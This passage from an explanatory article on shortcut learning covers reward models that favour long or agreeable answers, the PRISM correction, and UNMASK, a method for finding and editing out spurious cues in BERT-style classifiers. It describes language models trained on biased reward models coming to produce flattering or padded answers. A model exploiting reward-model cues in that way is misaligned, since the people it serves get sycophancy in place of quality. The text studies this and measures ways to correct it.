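With this reward, the cue increased searches on maths questions by at most 0.3 points, compared with up to 39.2 points before. Accuracy on GSM8K questions with the web-index cue rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

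It is less clear how the new reward achieved this. The test counts searches on maths questions with the cue, but the model never saw such questions in training, so the reward could not have penalised those searches. It could penalise searches on maths questions without the cue, and on factual questions that the judge rated as answerable from memory by a competent model. Either penalty might have made the model search less in general. The reported tests of this reward use only maths questions, so they do not show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

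### Length and agreement in reward models

The rewards in these experiments depended on whether an answer was correct. For open-ended requests, developers often use a reward model, a classifier trained on pairs of answers in which people, or sometimes another language model, have marked the better one. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that it assigns to the marked preference is

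1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, so m is a margin like that of a linear classifier. The quality of the answer is u, and b can be its length, its tone or how far it agrees with the user. If the longer answer is preferred in 70% of pairs, a score based on length alone lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.61. Judgments of quality are also noisy, so length may add information about the label, as colour does in the noisy version of Colored MNIST.

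A reward model's reliance on a cue also affects the language model that developers train to score highly on it. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, the language model will produce more of them, including ones where length or flattery does not indicate quality.

Ye and colleagues propose a correction for several such attributes at once, called PRISM. They measure length by counting characters and vocabulary by the share of distinct words, and they ask GPT-4o to score attributes such as agreement with the user from 0 to 10. The new loss is

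−ln σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂R

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the other terms work as follows:

- K measures how similar the two answers are in the listed attributes. It is 1 if they match and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The reward model therefore needs a larger margin on pairs where these attributes cannot explain the preference.
- R is the sum, over the attributes, of the squared correlation between the attribute and the reward model's scores in a batch of answers. It penalises scores that rise or fall with an attribute.
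- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two corrections. Both rise from 0.01 to 0.1 during training and then fall to 0.06.

Because λ₁ is at most 0.1, the first correction can increase a pair's influence on training by only about 10%, so most of the effect probably comes from R.

Ye and colleagues trained a reward model, PRISM, on about 796,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. On RewardBench, which has four categories of preference pairs, its average accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model built on the same language model and 87.0% for the best competing method. The largest gain over the standard model was in reasoning, from 86.4% to 93.1%. On a second test, RM-Bench, the standard model's scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and agreement, while PRISM's correlations were close to zero. Language models trained with PRISM's scores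 also won more comparisons against GPT-4's answers than those trained with the other reward models tested, and gave answers of moderate length.

The accuracy results on RM-Bench are weaker evidence. PRISM's reported average is 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. But its scores average 71.3% over the three difficulty levels and 73.1% over the four topics, and these two averages should be equal. On the hardest pairs, PRISM was right 46.9% of the time, and five of the twelve other models did better. Guessing would give 50%, so some feature of these pairs still seems to bias it towards the worse answer.

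A correlation of zero is also not always the right target. A good answer to a difficult question may need to be long, so removing all correlation with length could penalise useful detail. One of the attributes that Ye and colleagues extract is helpfulness, which is much closer to u than to b. They acknowledge that their method works better when the shortcuts are known in advance and that scoring attributes with a language model can be expensive.

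### Finding a cue and editing it out

UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava used to compare BERT and RoBERTa, does not need a list of known cues. For MultiNLI it works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each one, it writes a line of code that checks whether the pattern is present.
2. The system repairs or discards faulty code and merges duplicates, which reduced 625 candidates to 172.
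3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another. The ten with the best scores go forward.
4. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label has not changed. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

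A classifier counts as relying on a cue if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. The table shows BERT's average fall, in percentage points, for five of the ten cues.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall for BERT | Reliance confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
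| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

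The cue with the largest effect has one of the lower odds ratios, but it is present in 88.5% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, while the last cue is present in only 1% of contradictions. The negative result for the last cue is weak evidence because the test used only 27 distinct examples. Ravuru and Srivastava report that a test of that size would detect an effect as large as the measured one in only about a third of cases, so BERT may rely on this cue too.

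### How reliable the edits are

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 of the edits the system had accepted, half from MultiNLI and half from CivilComments. The edits removed the cue in 98 cases and left the correct label unchanged in 94. Five of the six label errors were in MultiNLI, where a rewrite sometimes weakened a contradiction, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Such an edit should lower the probability of contradiction even in a classifier that ignores the cue, so these errors can make reliance on the cue look larger than it is.

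Film reviews were a test in which UNMASK should find nothing, because the cues were ordinary sentiment words. Thirteen cues occurred often enough to test, and UNMASK confirmed none. The average change in probability was below 1 point. The edits have to preserve the opinion, so a rewrite that removes "excellent" must still praise the film. A classifier that recognizes the new wording as praise will give the same answer.

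Online comments are a harder case. UNMASK found ten cues in CivilComments, and both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten when the edits could remove several cues at once. Six of the cues contained names of demographic groups, and together they covered all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight groups that people had annotated in the dataset. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so this cue arguably belongs to u.

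### Using the cues as bias labels

The code for a cue can also label every training example, so researchers can use methods that need bias labels. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used these labels to retrain BERT's last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human labels.

Last-layer retraining did not help on MultiNLI. The best method there reweighted the groups and trained BERT together with a simple model that was given only the cues, to make BERT rely less on them. It raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shared words, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points.

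Simpler cues sometimes worked better. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a similar two-model method on CivilComments, without the reweighting, cues from UNMASK gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%. A list of the ten words most strongly associated with a label gave 69.3%, although all ten were insults and none named a demographic group.

UNMASK can find only patterns that a line of code can check, such as the word "ambiance", which usually excludes topics and writing styles. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a set of preference data for testing reward models. They found links between preference and length, formatting and apologetic refusals, but did not test whether any reward model relied on them. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Either the subset contains no such cues, or it contains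 cues that the code could not express.
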